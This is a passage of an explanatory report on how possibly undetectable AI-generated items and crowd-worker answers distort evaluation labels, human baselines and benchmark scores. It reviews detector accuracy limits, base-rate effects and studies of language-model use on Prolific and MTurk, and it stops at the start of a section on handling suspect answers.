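# Keeping evaluation labels reliable when test items may be undetectably AI-generated

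## What an evaluation label claims and how a synthetic item makes it false

An AI evaluation is a test with an answer key. Its makers collect items (exam questions, essays, photographs, recordings, chat transcripts) and label each one with the correct answer, the right category, or a judgement such as "this reply is dangerous". The system being tested produces an output for every item, and a person or a program compares the outputs with the labels. In the simplest case, the score is the share that match. The items and their labels together are the evaluation set, and a published set that many groups reuse is a benchmark. Capability evaluations measure how well a system does a task, while safety evaluations measure whether it behaves harmfully or how much it would help someone who means harm.

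Many labels depend on a claim about where something came from, such as that a person wrote an essay, a camera took a picture, or a physician gave a rating. Generative models now produce text, images and sound that people often cannot tell from authentic ones, so such a claim can be false without anyone noticing. An item, or an answer to one, is synthetic if a generative model produced all or most of it, and authentic if it came from the source that its label or description names. Keeping labels reliable when some supposedly authentic items may be synthetic is partly a statistical problem and partly a record-keeping one.

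### Why a score is only as good as its labels

*Data Annotation as Measurement* (Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec, 2026) treats labelling as a way of measuring the "ground truth", the true value of whatever the label is about, which may be unknown or in dispute. Harvey and colleagues point out that annotators would be unnecessary if the ground truth were available for every item. Because it isn't, evaluation makers use substitutes. A "gold label" is often an expert's judgement, and a "silver label" is the majority vote of several annotators. The usual quality check is whether annotators agree, but Harvey and colleagues object that people can agree while making the same mistake. For example, if five annotators all mistake a synthetic essay for a student's work, they agree perfectly and are all wrong. Annotators who each paste the question into the same chatbot will also largely agree.

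*Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026) audited a benchmark of scanned documents and found that about 10.5% of its category labels were wrong. If the test pages share that error rate, a classifier that sorted every page correctly would be marked wrong on the mislabelled ones and score about 89.5%. A system that scores 98.8% would therefore have to be reproducing most of the wrong labels. These errors have nothing to do with generative models, but a label that is wrong because the item is synthetic affects scores in the same way.

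Such errors also last because benchmark makers freeze their labels at release. Land (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, found that later benchmarks silently reused these labels, errors included.

### Origin labels, answer labels and human baselines

An origin label states how an item was made, for example "human-written" or "real photograph". Tests of detectors, which are programs that judge from an item's content alone whether it is synthetic, depend on these labels being correct. Dycke, Sakharova and colleagues (2026), in *'Your AI Text is not Mine'*, consider one human-or-AI label per document suitable for testing a filter against propaganda bots on social media. If a bot wrote some of the test posts labelled human, a filter that catches them loses points for false accusations, and its owner may well tune it to catch fewer bots, which is a safety failure. False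 labels can also distort a test that measures only skill. *IdeaLens* (2026) includes a task in which a program must separate peer reviews written by people from those written by models. If one of the "human" reviewers had used a chatbot to write the review, the scoring would penalize a program for detecting this and reward one for missing it.

An answer label gives the correct answer or judgement for an item, and it often also claims who gave it. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (2026) used an automated judge to score the safety of chatbot replies in simulated conversations with psychologically vulnerable users. Then 27 doctors recruited online rated a sample of 375 exchanges. The raters were verified medical doctors, but checking their credentials does not show whether they made the judgements themselves. Suppose, purely hypothetically, that several of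 them had copied their verdicts from a language model. The study would then partly be comparing the automated judge with another model instead of with doctors, and close agreement would be weak evidence of clinical safety.

In capability tests, the answer label is often a worked reference solution. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026), an expert re-grading of physics benchmarks, sorts apparent failures into three groups: model error, where the model is wrong; grader error, where the model is right but the grading program marks it wrong; and benchmark error, where the problem or its reference solution is defective. A mistaken solution that a model wrote under a physicist's name is a benchmark error, but it looks like a model error on the score sheet. Another model that makes the same mistake also gets credit for it. A correct solution secretly written by a model causes neither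 problem, although the description "expert-written" is still false.

Faulty answer keys can considerably lower measured accuracy, whatever caused the errors. When *HLE-Verified* (2026) corrected Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of very hard questions, accuracy rose by 7 to 10 points on average across eight models.

People do pass off model output as their own judgement. Cox (2026), in *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, reported that contractors hired to improve OpenAI's models had lost the work for doing this. One said it happened "all the time". Staff who review the contractors' output have written internal instructions not to use detection tools, because the tools are unreliable, and to go by the overall pattern instead. The work was for improving models, not for a published benchmark, but evaluation makers buy much the same sort of human judgement.

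A human baseline is the score people get on an evaluation, which can be compared with the AI system's score. Without one, a reader may not know whether 10% is a strong result or a poor one, as *Best Practice* (2026) points out. That guidance comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union. Wei, Paskov and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that baselines need more rigour and transparency before comparisons between people and AI mean much. A baseline can be wrong because some of the people secretly used a model.

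*Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which one group had an AI assistant for a task and a control group did not. The researchers checked control participants who had left the experiment's web page partway through. They found direct evidence of possible AI use for 6% of the control group, and suspected another 7% because their text had grown in abrupt jumps, like the text of people who used the assistant. Roughly 13% of the control group may therefore have used AI, so the experiment, if anything, understates the assistant's benefit. *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (2026) found little AI use in the settings it studied, though a manual check still confirmed 61 assisted submissions to tasks that had explicitly banned AI.

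In a safety study, underestimating an effect is more dangerous than overestimating it. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) tested whether language models helped novices do laboratory work, comparing novices who had the models and the internet with novices who had only the internet. The researchers supplied the laptops and phones, blocked all known language-model tools with firewalls on the network and the devices, and banned messaging apps and email. The trial found no significant difference on its core set of tasks. Widespread secret use of language models in the control group would tend to produce the same result, so much of the conclusion depends on the firewalls.

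### When origin does not matter

Some labels describe a property that anyone can check in the item itself. If a piece of code is labeled "passes these tests", an evaluator can run the tests and get the same result whether a person or a model wrote the code. An evaluator can also check the answer to a sum, or whether White has mate in two in a chess position, without knowing who produced the item. It may be fine to fill a test set of this kind with generated items.

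The check has to be reliable. SWE-Bench is a benchmark that has models repair real software and uses test suites to check the repairs. *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* (2026) cites an audit, UTBoost, that found incorrect repairs among those that had passed. The label "fixes the bug" was false for these repairs even though they passed their tests, and knowing who wrote the code would not have revealed the error.

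A subtler exception arises when a test set is described as "questions that real users asked". If a model wrote a third of the questions, that description is false even if every answer label is correct. The score is still accurate for those questions, but it is weaker evidence of how the system will do with real users, who may ask messier or stranger things. Whether a synthetic item does harm therefore depends on the conclusion someone draws from the score as well as on the label.

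### What "AI-written" has to mean before it can be wrong

Whether a model wrote a text is often not a simple yes-or-no matter, though this report has so far treated it as one. *Who Wrote This?* (Schnell, 2026) describes several ways of producing an essay. One writer produces the whole draft and uses a model just to fix grammatical mistakes. Another gets the outline from a model but writes all the sentences. A third provides the argument, has a model draft the essay, and then reworks each paragraph and fixes errors in the reasoning. It is unclear which of these essays should count as AI-written.

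Schnell, a mathematical scientist at the University of Michigan, puts the difficulty in a line of notation. Let Z be the complete history of how a document came about, which normally nobody has observed, and let X be the finished text. Anyone who labels the document "human" or "AI" applies some rule g that reduces the history to a single label Y:

Y = g(Z)

A detector predicts Y from X alone. Its predictions can be very accurate even if g has little to do with what its user wants to know. Until somebody states g, the label has no definite content, so it cannot be true or false. Schnell lists several candidate rules, and applying four of them to his three essays gives the following results.

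| How the essay came about | "AI" if any machine-produced words remain | "AI" if most words came from a model | "AI" if a model wrote the first draft | "AI" if the structure or main argument came from a model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Person drafts, AI corrects grammar | AI | Human | Human | Human |
| AI outlines, person writes every sentence | Human | Human | Human | AI |
| Person supplies argument, AI drafts, person reconstructs every paragraph | AI, unless no machine wording survives | Depends on how much survives | AI | Depends on who set the structure |

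Published definitions do not settle which texts count as AI-generated. One definition collected in *On the Detectability of LLM-Generated Text* (2025) counts any text "produced, modified, or extended by a machine", which includes the essay with corrected grammar and, read strictly, most spell-checked text. Another possible rule g counts only text "wholly or largely produced by a generative model". This rule clearly excludes the grammar-corrected essay, but whether it includes the reconstructed draft depends on how much counts as "largely".

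Dycke and colleagues express that decision numerically. They call a text's history its genesis, and record whether each token (a word or piece of a word) came from the person, the model or a mixture of both. A document is labelled "AI" if its share of AI tokens is at least a threshold τ, and "human" otherwise. If 120 tokens of a 400-token text came from a model, the share is 0.3, so the same text is "AI" at τ = 0.25 and "human" at τ = 0.5. Dycke and colleagues observe that datasets often leave the threshold unspecified, which means that two datasets can give the same document opposite labels without either label being wrong.

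They also describe a definition that ignores who or what produced a passage. It counts the passage as human if its word sequences occur in a reference collection of human writing, since models sometimes reproduce text that people wrote. This label can be checked from the text, so a hidden origin cannot make it false. But the same problem then applies to the reference collection, because someone has to be sure that people wrote it.

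One response to mixed authorship is to use a finer label. *IdeaLens* separates who supplied the ideas from who wrote the prose, which gives four categories instead of two and puts the second of Schnell's writers in a different category from a person who has a model polish a finished text. Another response is to replace the categories with a measured share of human contribution. *Likelihood Is Not Authorship* (2026) tested a version that measures a person's contribution by how much it helps a language model predict the finished text, and a few meaningless strings scored higher than an article's key ideas. A finer scale can therefore still mislead if it uses a bad rule for what counts as contribution.

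The right rule depends on the question. Schnell distinguishes attribution (which kind of source best explains this text?) from authentication (what connects this work to this person?) and compliance (did the person keep to the conditions?). A student can be the author of an essay and still have used forbidden help. For a human baseline, the question is nearly always compliance, because a participant who reads a chatbot's answer before writing has spoiled the baseline even if they wrote every word themselves.

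Schnell's own paper shows why a text alone is not enough evidence of how it was written. GPT-5.6 Pro proposed early structures for the paper and generated parts of early drafts, and Schnell then rewrote most sections. Readers know this because he recorded it, and several different writing processes could have produced the same words.

### Contamination, leakage and the error rates of a detector

The kind of contamination that concerns labels is synthetic material passing as authentic in an evaluation set. The International Network and much of the field also use "contamination" to mean leakage, where test questions or answers get into a system's training data, so that it may score higher than it would on unseen items.

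The contamination rate is the share of supposedly authentic items that are synthetic. If an evaluation set has 1,000 essays filed as human-written and a model wrote 80 of them, the rate is 8%. A detector's sensitivity is the share of synthetic items it flags, and its specificity is the share of authentic items it leaves unflagged. If both are 95%, as in Schnell's worked example, the detector would on average flag 76 of the 80 synthetic essays and wrongly flag 46 of the 920 authentic ones. An evaluator who trusted the labels would count all 122 flags as false alarms. To measure sensitivity or specificity properly, the evaluator needs items of known origin.

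## What can be learned from inspecting an item

The easiest way to check an origin label is to look at the item itself. A person can judge whether it is AI-generated, or a detector can score it. Probability theory limits how accurate any such method can be, and many recent experiments have measured how accurate people and detectors are in practice.

### The limit on any detector

Schnell derives the limit for a simplified case in which every text comes entirely from a person or entirely from a model. Let P_H(x) be the probability that the human source produces a particular text x, and P_A(x) the probability that the model does. Suppose that the two sources are equally common, and that the detector has an impossible advantage: it has both probabilities exactly, for every text. Its best policy is to name whichever source was more likely to produce the text. It still errs whenever the text really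 came from the less likely source, so each text x adds ½ min{P_H(x), P_A(x)} to its average error. Summing over all texts gives

smallest average error = ½ Σ min{P_H(x), P_A(x)}

The sum measures how far the two distributions overlap. One minus this overlap is the total variation distance, or TV, which also equals half the sum of the differences |P_H(x) − P_A(x)|. Therefore

smallest average error = (1 − TV) / 2

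A toy world with only three possible texts shows how this works.

| Text | Probability from a person | Probability from the model | Smaller of the two |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| B | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.1 |

The overlap is 0.4, so the total variation distance (TV) is 0.6 and the smallest average error is 0.2. The best detector achieves this by labeling A human and C synthetic and guessing on B. If the model matched people exactly, TV would be 0 and the error would be 0.5, the same as a coin toss. An error of zero requires TV = 1, meaning that no text a person might write could also come from the model.

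For some evaluation items, TV must be close to 0. A rating of "unsafe" for a chatbot's reply is the same single word whether a doctor or another chatbot gave it, so inspecting one such rating reveals almost nothing about its source. An essay contains much more evidence about who or what wrote it.

The average also hides a trade-off between false alarms and misses. *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues, 2023) uses a standard result, Le Cam's lemma, which says that the false-positive rate (the share of authentic items that a detector flags) plus the share of synthetic items it misses is at least 1 − TV. If TV is 0.6 and an evaluator tolerates false alarms on only 1% of human texts, the detector can catch at most 61% of synthetic texts, and it may catch far fewer. In the toy world, people write C a tenth of the time, so the detector can flag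 only one C in ten to keep false alarms at 1%, and it catches 7% of the model's texts.

### Closer distributions and longer texts

Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, express the limit through a common measure of detector quality, the AUROC. This is the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen synthetic text a higher score than a randomly chosen human one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. They prove that for any detector

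AUROC ≤ ½ + TV − TV²/2

The ceiling is 0.92 when TV = 0.6 and about 0.6 when TV = 0.1. A detector can catch 90% of synthetic texts while falsely flagging 1% of human ones only if TV is at least 0.89.

The theorem is uncontroversial, but the pessimistic part of the argument is an assumption that more advanced models imitate people more closely, which shrinks TV and makes detection harder. Nobody can measure TV directly for real prose because there are far too many possible texts, so Sadasivan and colleagues tested the assumption in two simpler settings. They first trained small networks on artificial three-token sequences, for which they could calculate TV exactly, and found that it fell as the networks grew. They then compared four sizes of GPT-2, a 2019 language model, with the web text it imitates, sorting all tokens into five groups to make the counting feasible. The larger models again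 came closer. Both experiments support the assumption for models trained only to imitate text. Today's chatbots receive further training that makes their writing distinctive, so more capable chatbots do not necessarily write more like people.

Chakraborty and colleagues consider a detector that has several texts from the same source. If TV is above zero, however small, evidence accumulates across the texts. In the toy world, the best detector's error is 20% with one text, 14% with two and about 4% with five. In general, the number of independent texts needed for a given AUROC grows roughly as 1/TV², so halving TV requires about four times as many texts. In one of their experiments, giving a simple detector two passages from the same source instead of one raised its AUROC from 73% to 97%.

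The survey *Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection* (2023) explains why the two results are compatible. When the total variation distance between human and AI text is small, a verdict on one short text is nearly random, but enough text can make the verdict reliable unless the two distributions are identical. A longer document helps for the same reason, though less than the same amount of independent text, because neighbouring sentences repeat much of the same evidence. Schnell adds that lengthening a text cannot increase the best possible detector's error, but that this error need not fall towards zero without further assumptions.

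Chakraborty and colleagues consider a social media account with hundreds of posts, all from a person or all from a bot. Items in an evaluation set are harder to pool. If 500 strangers each contributed one essay, the evaluator has only one text per source and cannot pool them. Pooling works better for a contractor who wrote 200 reference answers, provided the contractor used a model for all of them or none. If the contractor used a model only on the hard questions, pooling all the answers would make the model-written ones harder to detect.

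### Why most flags can be wrong

So far this section has treated the two sources as equally common. In a set of supposedly authentic items, synthetic ones may be rare, and then even a good detector's flags can be mostly false alarms. Schnell gives the example of 10,000 essays, 1% of them synthetic, and a detector with 95% sensitivity and 95% specificity. The detector flags 95 of the 100 synthetic essays and 495 (5%) of the 9,900 human ones, so only 95 of its 590 flags, or about 16%, are correct.

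If half the essays were synthetic, 95% of the same detector's flags would be right. In the earlier example of 1,000 essays with 8% contamination, 76 of the 122 flags are right, or 62%. If the detector flagged only 0.5% of human essays instead of 5%, about 66% of its flags would be right even at 1% contamination.

In the toy world, the model is seven times as likely as a person to produce text C. But if only 1% of items are synthetic, the odds start at 99 to 1 in favour of a person, and seeing text C lowers them only to 99 to 7. The item is still about 93% likely to be human, and a detector designed only to minimize errors would never flag anything.

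A score such as "98% AI-generated" doesn't avoid the problem. Schnell points out that it may be a rescaled model output or an estimated share of AI-like sentences. Even a real probability depends on an assumed contamination rate, and a detector calibrated on equal numbers of human and synthetic texts will be badly wrong where synthetic texts are rare.

### How well people do

*Is it Cake or is it AI?* (Ramos, 2026) reviewed 30 studies from 2025 and 2026 in which people tried to tell AI-generated content from human-made content. Most of the studies' 34 accuracy estimates were close to 50%, the accuracy expected from guessing, and only eight were statistically above chance. Voices were easiest to identify, with all three estimates above chance, followed by images (three of seven) and text (two of 24).

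The count of eight makes human detection look somewhat worse than it is. Ramos calculated the margins of error from the number of raters, and several studies had fewer than ten. In one study, two people who rated applicants to a physical therapy programme identified AI-written personal statements with 97% and 99% accuracy, but the eight exclude this result because two raters are too few to support conclusions about raters in general. Ramos also searched only one database and screened the first 1,200 of 22,541 records. The review is good evidence that an ordinary reader's opinion is of little use, but weaker evidence that nobody can do better.

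Suspicion also seems to help people tell AI from humans. In one reviewed study, people judged whether they had been chatting with a person or an AI system. Those who knew beforehand that it might be an AI were right 85% of the time, compared with 52% for those who did not. Annotators who are busy labelling something else are probably more like the second group.

Expertise in the subject does not necessarily help people detect forgeries. In *Biomedical Research Images Manipulated by Generative AI to Alter Scientific Outcomes*, Luo, Tang and colleagues (2026) used an image model to forge a version of each of 52 authentic images from 16 published studies, changing the apparent result of the experiment. The images showed either western blots, which display proteins as dark bands, or tumours grown in animals. Twenty-four researchers with doctorates, all active peer reviewers familiar with such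 images, averaged 50.5% accuracy. They called 38.5% of the forgeries fake and the same share of the authentic images, so on average their verdicts gave no information about which images were forged.

Two of the three commercial detectors that Luo and colleagues tried did better than the experts, with AUROCs of 0.790 and 0.733, while the third scored 0.485. The images therefore contained some evidence of forgery that the experts missed. In general, such experiments can show that two distributions differ, but not that they are the same. Luo and colleagues also kept only successful forgeries, so their figures describe what a determined forger could submit, and only for two kinds of image.

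Radiologists did better with synthetic chest X-rays, recognizing 45.0% of them and wrongly suspecting 7.6% of the real ones in *Detectability and healthcare implications of generative AI–synthesized chest radiographs*. Their judgments are informative, but an evaluator who relied on them would leave more than half of the synthetic images in the set.

### How well detectors do

Some commercial text detectors are now very accurate on unaltered text. *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025) tested three commercial detectors and an older open-source one on 1,992 human passages from news, blogs, product reviews, restaurant reviews, novels and résumés. Four language models each produced a matching passage for every human one. The commercial detector Pangram had essentially no false positives or false negatives on medium and long passages, and it was the only detector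 that could keep false alarms to 0.5% of human texts without missing much AI text. Its AUROC was at least 0.9979 for every combination of genre and model. The open-source detector, trained on GPT-2's output, was often close to guessing and sometimes worse. Jabarian and Imas do not expect their results to last, since models, detectors and users keep changing.

The research group Epoch AI found largely the same when it tested the June 2026 versions of Pangram, GPTZero and Originality.ai. Its human-written sample was 495 passages of about 500 words by 99 published authors. Pangram and GPTZero flagged none of them, and Originality.ai flagged 4%, nearly all of them fiction. The detectors missed at most 1% of the text that newer models wrote from a plain request. They missed 10% to 18% of the text in which the models imitated a particular author, and 24% to 29% of such imitations in scientific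 writing.

Zero false alarms in 495 passages is a strong result, but a true rate of about 0.6% could plausibly produce it even if the passages were independent. Passages by the same author are not fully independent, so the true rate could be higher. In Schnell's population of 10,000 essays, a rate of 0.6% would mean about 59 false alarms alongside at most 100 correct flags.

Detectors perform much worse once people and models have both worked on a text. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues, 2026) tested Pangram and GPTZero on 642 published abstracts from chemistry, computer science, political science and theology, and on versions that a language model had revised or written from scratch. The detectors flagged between 38% and 80% of the abstracts that the model had only revised, but fewer than 4% of the AI versions after a commercial rewriting tool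 had processed them. They were therefore far more likely to flag an abstract that someone had written and openly polished with a model than a wholly generated one that someone had tried to disguise.

Whether a flag on a revised abstract is an error depends on the labelling rule, so Karr and colleagues report the same flags both as correct detections and as false alarms. They also note that the revisions went beyond correcting grammar. The near-total failure after further rewriting is harder to attribute to the labelling rule, because the abstracts counted include some that a model had written from scratch.

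Many tests of robustness make detectors look better than they are, because researchers usually alter only the synthetic texts and compare them with unaltered human ones. Shill and Nandi (2026), in *Attacking Only Half the Data*, altered both. They ran nine publicly available detectors on two collections of text, with each threshold set to flag 1% of unaltered human documents. A simple detector, which scores a text by the probability a language model assigns to its words, had an AUROC of 0.752 on unaltered text. One alteration to the synthetic texts alone raised this to 0.996. Altering the human texts in the same way as well lowered it to 0.576, and the detector flagged 98% of the altered human texts. On the second collection, it flagged all of them.

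Detection seemed to improve because the detectors were picking up the alteration rather than the model's writing. Across both collections, 39 combinations of detector and alteration seemed to improve detection, but none of these improvements remained significant when Shill and Nandi altered the human texts too. Most of the alterations barely affected the false-positive rate, and simple text cleaning reversed some of the most damaging ones. But an evaluation maker can easily introduce a similar difference between human and synthetic texts by accident. If the human essays come from scanned documents and the synthetic ones straight from a model, a detector can score well by recognizing scanning errors.

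Better models may not always be harder to detect. In the same experiments, Binoculars, one of the nine detectors, separated ChatGPT's text from human text perfectly but scored 0.430, worse than guessing, on an older model called MPT. The generation settings also matter, because every perfect score came from text generated by always choosing the likeliest next word, while MPT's text involved random choices. The collections date from 2024, so the exact numbers may not apply to current systems.

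### Why these results are compatible

Three of these studies tested Pangram, with results ranging from nearly perfect to nearly useless. They used different versions of Pangram, but the material they tested it on differed much more.

| What Pangram examined | Share it did not flag | Source |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Passages that models wrote from a plain request | 0% | Epoch AI |
| New abstracts that a model wrote from the article | about 3% | Karr and colleagues |
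| Passages imitating a particular author | 10% | Epoch AI |
| Scientific passages imitating a particular author | 25% | Epoch AI |
| Published abstracts that a model had revised | 20–36% | Karr and colleagues |
| AI versions of abstracts after further rewriting | 97–98% | Karr and colleagues |

These figures don't contradict each other, because TV is a distance between two particular distributions and each row has a different distribution on the machine side. The human side varies just as much. Schnell objects to the idea of a single distribution of human writing, since a schoolchild in an exam, a novelist on a fifteenth revision and a scientist writing in a second language are different sources. A detector's sensitivity and specificity therefore depend on the population and on how the text was produced.

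Schnell compares two older studies of how detectors treat non-native English speakers. In 2023, seven detectors wrongly flagged an average of 61.3% of 91 English essays by non-native speakers. The rate fell to 11.6% after ChatGPT had revised the essays, so more AI involvement made them look more human. Other researchers then built detectors specifically for essays from a graduate admissions test, which separated human from ChatGPT essays almost perfectly and showed no sign of disadvantaging non-native speakers. An evaluator checking student essays in a second language would therefore learn little from a detector's accuracy on newspaper articles.

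Some methods provide more evidence than the finished item contains. A model's provider can add a watermark, a hidden statistical signal that directly increases TV. An evaluator can also question the supposed author. Schnell shows that choosing each question based on earlier answers may raise the best achievable TV and never lowers it. Luo and colleagues recommend that journals require the original uncropped images. All of these methods need cooperation from someone other than the person inspecting the item, and most need it before or soon after the item is made.

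### Detectors need correct labels too

An evaluator could try measuring a detector's error rates on the exact kind of item in question. It is fairly easy to measure how often the detector misses AI-generated items, because the evaluator can generate them. But to measure how often it flags human-made items, the evaluator needs items that certainly came from people, and the detector was supposed to provide that certainty.

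Researchers usually avoid this problem by selecting material by date. Jabarian and Imas used human text from before 2020. Epoch AI used passages published before 2022 and checked them against archived copies. Gosselin (2025), in *AI detectors are poor western blot classifiers*, used authentic blots from articles that predate generative AI. A correct date is good evidence, but this method works only for old material. It can't be used for this year's exam answers or for a human baseline on a task invented last month.

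Karr and colleagues faced this limit. Pangram and GPTZero flagged none of the 306 abstracts from 2013–2015, but of the 336 from 2023–2025, Pangram flagged 14.9% and GPTZero 8.9%. The flagged abstracts could all be false positives, could all have been written with a model's help, or could be any mixture of the two. The data fit each possibility equally well, so Karr and colleagues call these figures flag rates rather than false-positive rates.

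Some indirect evidence points towards real use of AI. Pangram flagged 26.6% of the recent abstracts in theology and 2.1% of those in chemistry, but none of the 74 older theology abstracts. This suggests that theologians' usual style doesn't explain the flags, even though scores tended to be higher for texts with many long and academic words. Academic style may still have changed, perhaps because people have picked up habits from chatbots. Identifying the false alarms among the roughly 50 flagged abstracts would require the authors' drafts or an honest account of how they wrote them.

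Ignoring the problem can produce a bad detector as well as a misleading score. Suppose a developer has 1,000 essays labelled human, 80 of which are synthetic, and sets the detector's threshold to flag only 1% of them, or ten essays. Even if all ten are synthetic, the detector misses the other 70, and it will miss most similar text in use. The developer still sees a false-positive rate of 1%. Shill and Nandi found this kind of mislabelling, with machine text labelled as human, in a benchmark made for testing detectors.

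Cleaning the test set with the detector first does not help. If an evaluator deletes every supposedly human item that the detector flags and then tests the same detector on the rest, the detector will produce no false alarms, however bad it is.

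## Crowd workers and survey respondents who answer with language models

An evaluator who needs new human answers usually buys them online. On a crowdsourcing platform, a researcher posts a small task, such as rating a chatbot's reply or summarising an article, and strangers do it for a small payment. Most of the research on workers who answer with language models concerns two platforms, Prolific and Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk). MTurk closed permanently on 30 September 2026, but answers collected there remain in researchers' datasets.

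*Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 155 researchers, 100 of whom had collected free text through crowdsourcing. Of these 100, 58 had used crowdsourcing to evaluate model output, 45 to annotate or code texts, and 36 to check data. Crowd workers therefore supply many of the ratings, reference answers and human baselines that evaluations depend on.

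Workers earn a fixed sum per task and a chatbot can do many of the tasks in seconds, which gives them a financial reason to use one, though money may not be their main motive. In a survey of about 800 Prolific participants, roughly a third said they had at some point used a language model to answer open-ended survey questions, according to Stanford's business school. The most common reason was needing help to express their thoughts. Kuruvila, Naidu and Song (2026) have registered an experiment with about 3,000 participants, *Measuring Economic Determinants of AI Use in Online Data Markets*, which is due to run until the end of December 2026 and should provide more evidence on the role of pay.

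### The summarising experiments of 2023

The first widely cited estimate of language model use by crowd workers is from June 2023. In *Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023) reran part of a 2019 experiment in which MTurk workers had summarised medical abstracts. The original experiment measured how information gets lost when people summarise, so summaries written by a model would have been useless. For the rerun, they paid workers $1 for a summary of about 100 words and collected 46 distinct summaries from 44 workers.

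General-purpose detectors did badly on this material. GPTZero, for example, identified only six of ten summaries that ChatGPT had written. Veselovsky and colleagues therefore trained their own classifier on the human summaries from 2019 and on ChatGPT's summaries of the same abstracts. It marked 21 of the 46 new summaries (46%) as synthetic at a threshold of 50% probability, and 15 (33%) at a threshold of 98%. The often-repeated range of 33–46% reflects only this choice of threshold. Because there were so few summaries, the margins of error extend from 20% to 61%.

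The researchers also used recorded keystrokes to check the classifier. Workers had typed five summaries without pasting anything, and the classifier marked none of them as synthetic at the stricter threshold. That is encouraging, but five summaries are too few to show that false alarms are rare. Better evidence comes from 13 summaries that workers had at least partly pasted but that shared little text with the abstract. The classifier marked ten as synthetic, which suggests that the workers were pasting a model's output rather than rearranging the original.

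The following month, a larger team that included two Prolific employees repeated the task on Prolific, collecting 161 summaries under instructions that did not mention AI (Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025, *Prevalence and Prevention of Large Language Model Use in Crowd Work*). They estimated the share of synthetic summaries from the classifier's scores in three ways, one of which corrects for the classifier's errors, and got between 33% and 35% each time. The classifier did not use keystrokes, yet it marked as synthetic 55% of the summaries from workers who had copied and pasted, and only 9% of those from workers who had not.

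### Asking workers not to use a model

The same team then tested whether researchers could prevent this. They randomly divided 720 Prolific workers into nine groups, combining three kinds of request with three levels of obstacle. For the indirect request, they asked workers to summarise the abstract in their own words. For the direct one, they told workers not to use ChatGPT or other AI models and warned them that the researchers would be monitoring. To create obstacles, they showed some workers the abstract only as an image and prevented others from copying and pasting. In the study's preprint, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2023) gave the classifier's estimate for every group.

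| Request | No obstacle | Abstract shown as an image | Copy and paste disabled |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 27.6% | 21.5% | 24.1% |
| Indirect | 28.5% | 19.8% | 19.3% |
| Direct | 24.0% | 15.9% | 15.8% |

A direct request combined with either obstacle reduced estimated use from about 28% to 16%. Neither the request nor disabled pasting had much effect alone. Each estimate has a margin of error of roughly five or six points, so small differences between groups mean little. The group with no request and no obstacle had the same instructions as the workers three weeks earlier, but its estimated use was about 28%, compared with about 35% for them.

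Asking workers afterwards whether they had used a model missed many cases, and so did checking for strict signs of model use, such as an impossibly short completion time or leftover text from ChatGPT's web page. The signs identified 31 workers, only 11 of whom admitted using a model. Another 31 workers admitted using ChatGPT although the signs had not identified them.

Prevention also had drawbacks. Disabling copy and paste removes one of the best signs of model use, so workers who still use a model are harder to identify. The direct request slightly lowered the quality of the summaries, measured by how many of the abstract's essential keywords they kept. Summaries classified as synthetic kept 40% of these keywords, against 31% for the others, and were more similar to each other. An evaluation maker who collects several summaries and keeps the best as references may therefore favour the synthetic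 ones.

### The same survey on two platforms

The summarising task is close to a worst case, because it is tedious for people and easy for a model. In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) instead used a five-minute survey about drones and privacy that resembled ordinary research in their field. They recruited 250 people in July and August 2025 and recorded what participants copied, pasted and typed.

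The researchers' main test flagged anyone who copied text from the survey and pasted in at least ten words from elsewhere. It also flagged people who pasted at least once per open-ended question, since someone can show a chatbot a screenshot without copying anything. The researchers also counted everyone who admitted using a model. A single copy or paste wasn't enough, because 31% of participants had done so at least once. *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* (2026) reports that 45% of participants in a Prolific pilot study tried to copy or paste on a page with an open-ended question, but this figure must include people who did so for innocent reasons.

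Using the same survey and entry requirements on both platforms, Xu and Malkin flagged 8% of participants on Prolific (4 of 50) and 83.7% on MTurk (41 of 49). The gap is far too large to be chance, but the true rate for this survey on Prolific could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 19%. About 41% of the MTurk participants also had internet addresses closely related to those of others, which may mean that some were working together or that one person held several accounts.

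Xu and Malkin had no independent record of who had used a model. They also counted any help with an open-ended answer, including help with grammar, because they could not tell a polished answer from a generated one. Their rates therefore only approximate contamination rates.

On Prolific, none of the 50 people asked to promise not to use AI were flagged, and one of the 50 given a survey twice as long was flagged. Neither result differed significantly from the four flags in the original survey. On MTurk, Xu and Malkin disabled copy and paste for another 51 people. Fewer people used a model, but the answers were no better. At least 27.5% still appeared to have used one, and 29.4% gave useless answers, such as "yes" to an open-ended question. For 13.7%, the keystroke record was missing, perhaps because they had tampered with the survey's code.

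The flagged participants were also more comfortable than the others with drones filming them in private spaces such as bedrooms, and less likely to support strict rules on data. These differences would matter to an evaluation that compares a model's values with the public's. However, 41 of the 46 flagged participants came from MTurk, and 145 of the 153 others came from Prolific, so the comparison is largely between two platforms. MTurk's participants might have differed in the same way even if nobody had used a model. Xu and Malkin suspect that some flagged participants clicked through the multiple-choice questions at random, because only 67% of the flagged group, compared with 91% of the others, passed a reading check that every chatbot the researchers tried could answer.

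These results don't show that model use on Prolific fell from a third in 2023 to 8% in 2025. The tasks differed in how much a model could help, and a classifier that reads the finished text doesn't count the same cases as a test based on pasting.

### What researchers do with suspect answers

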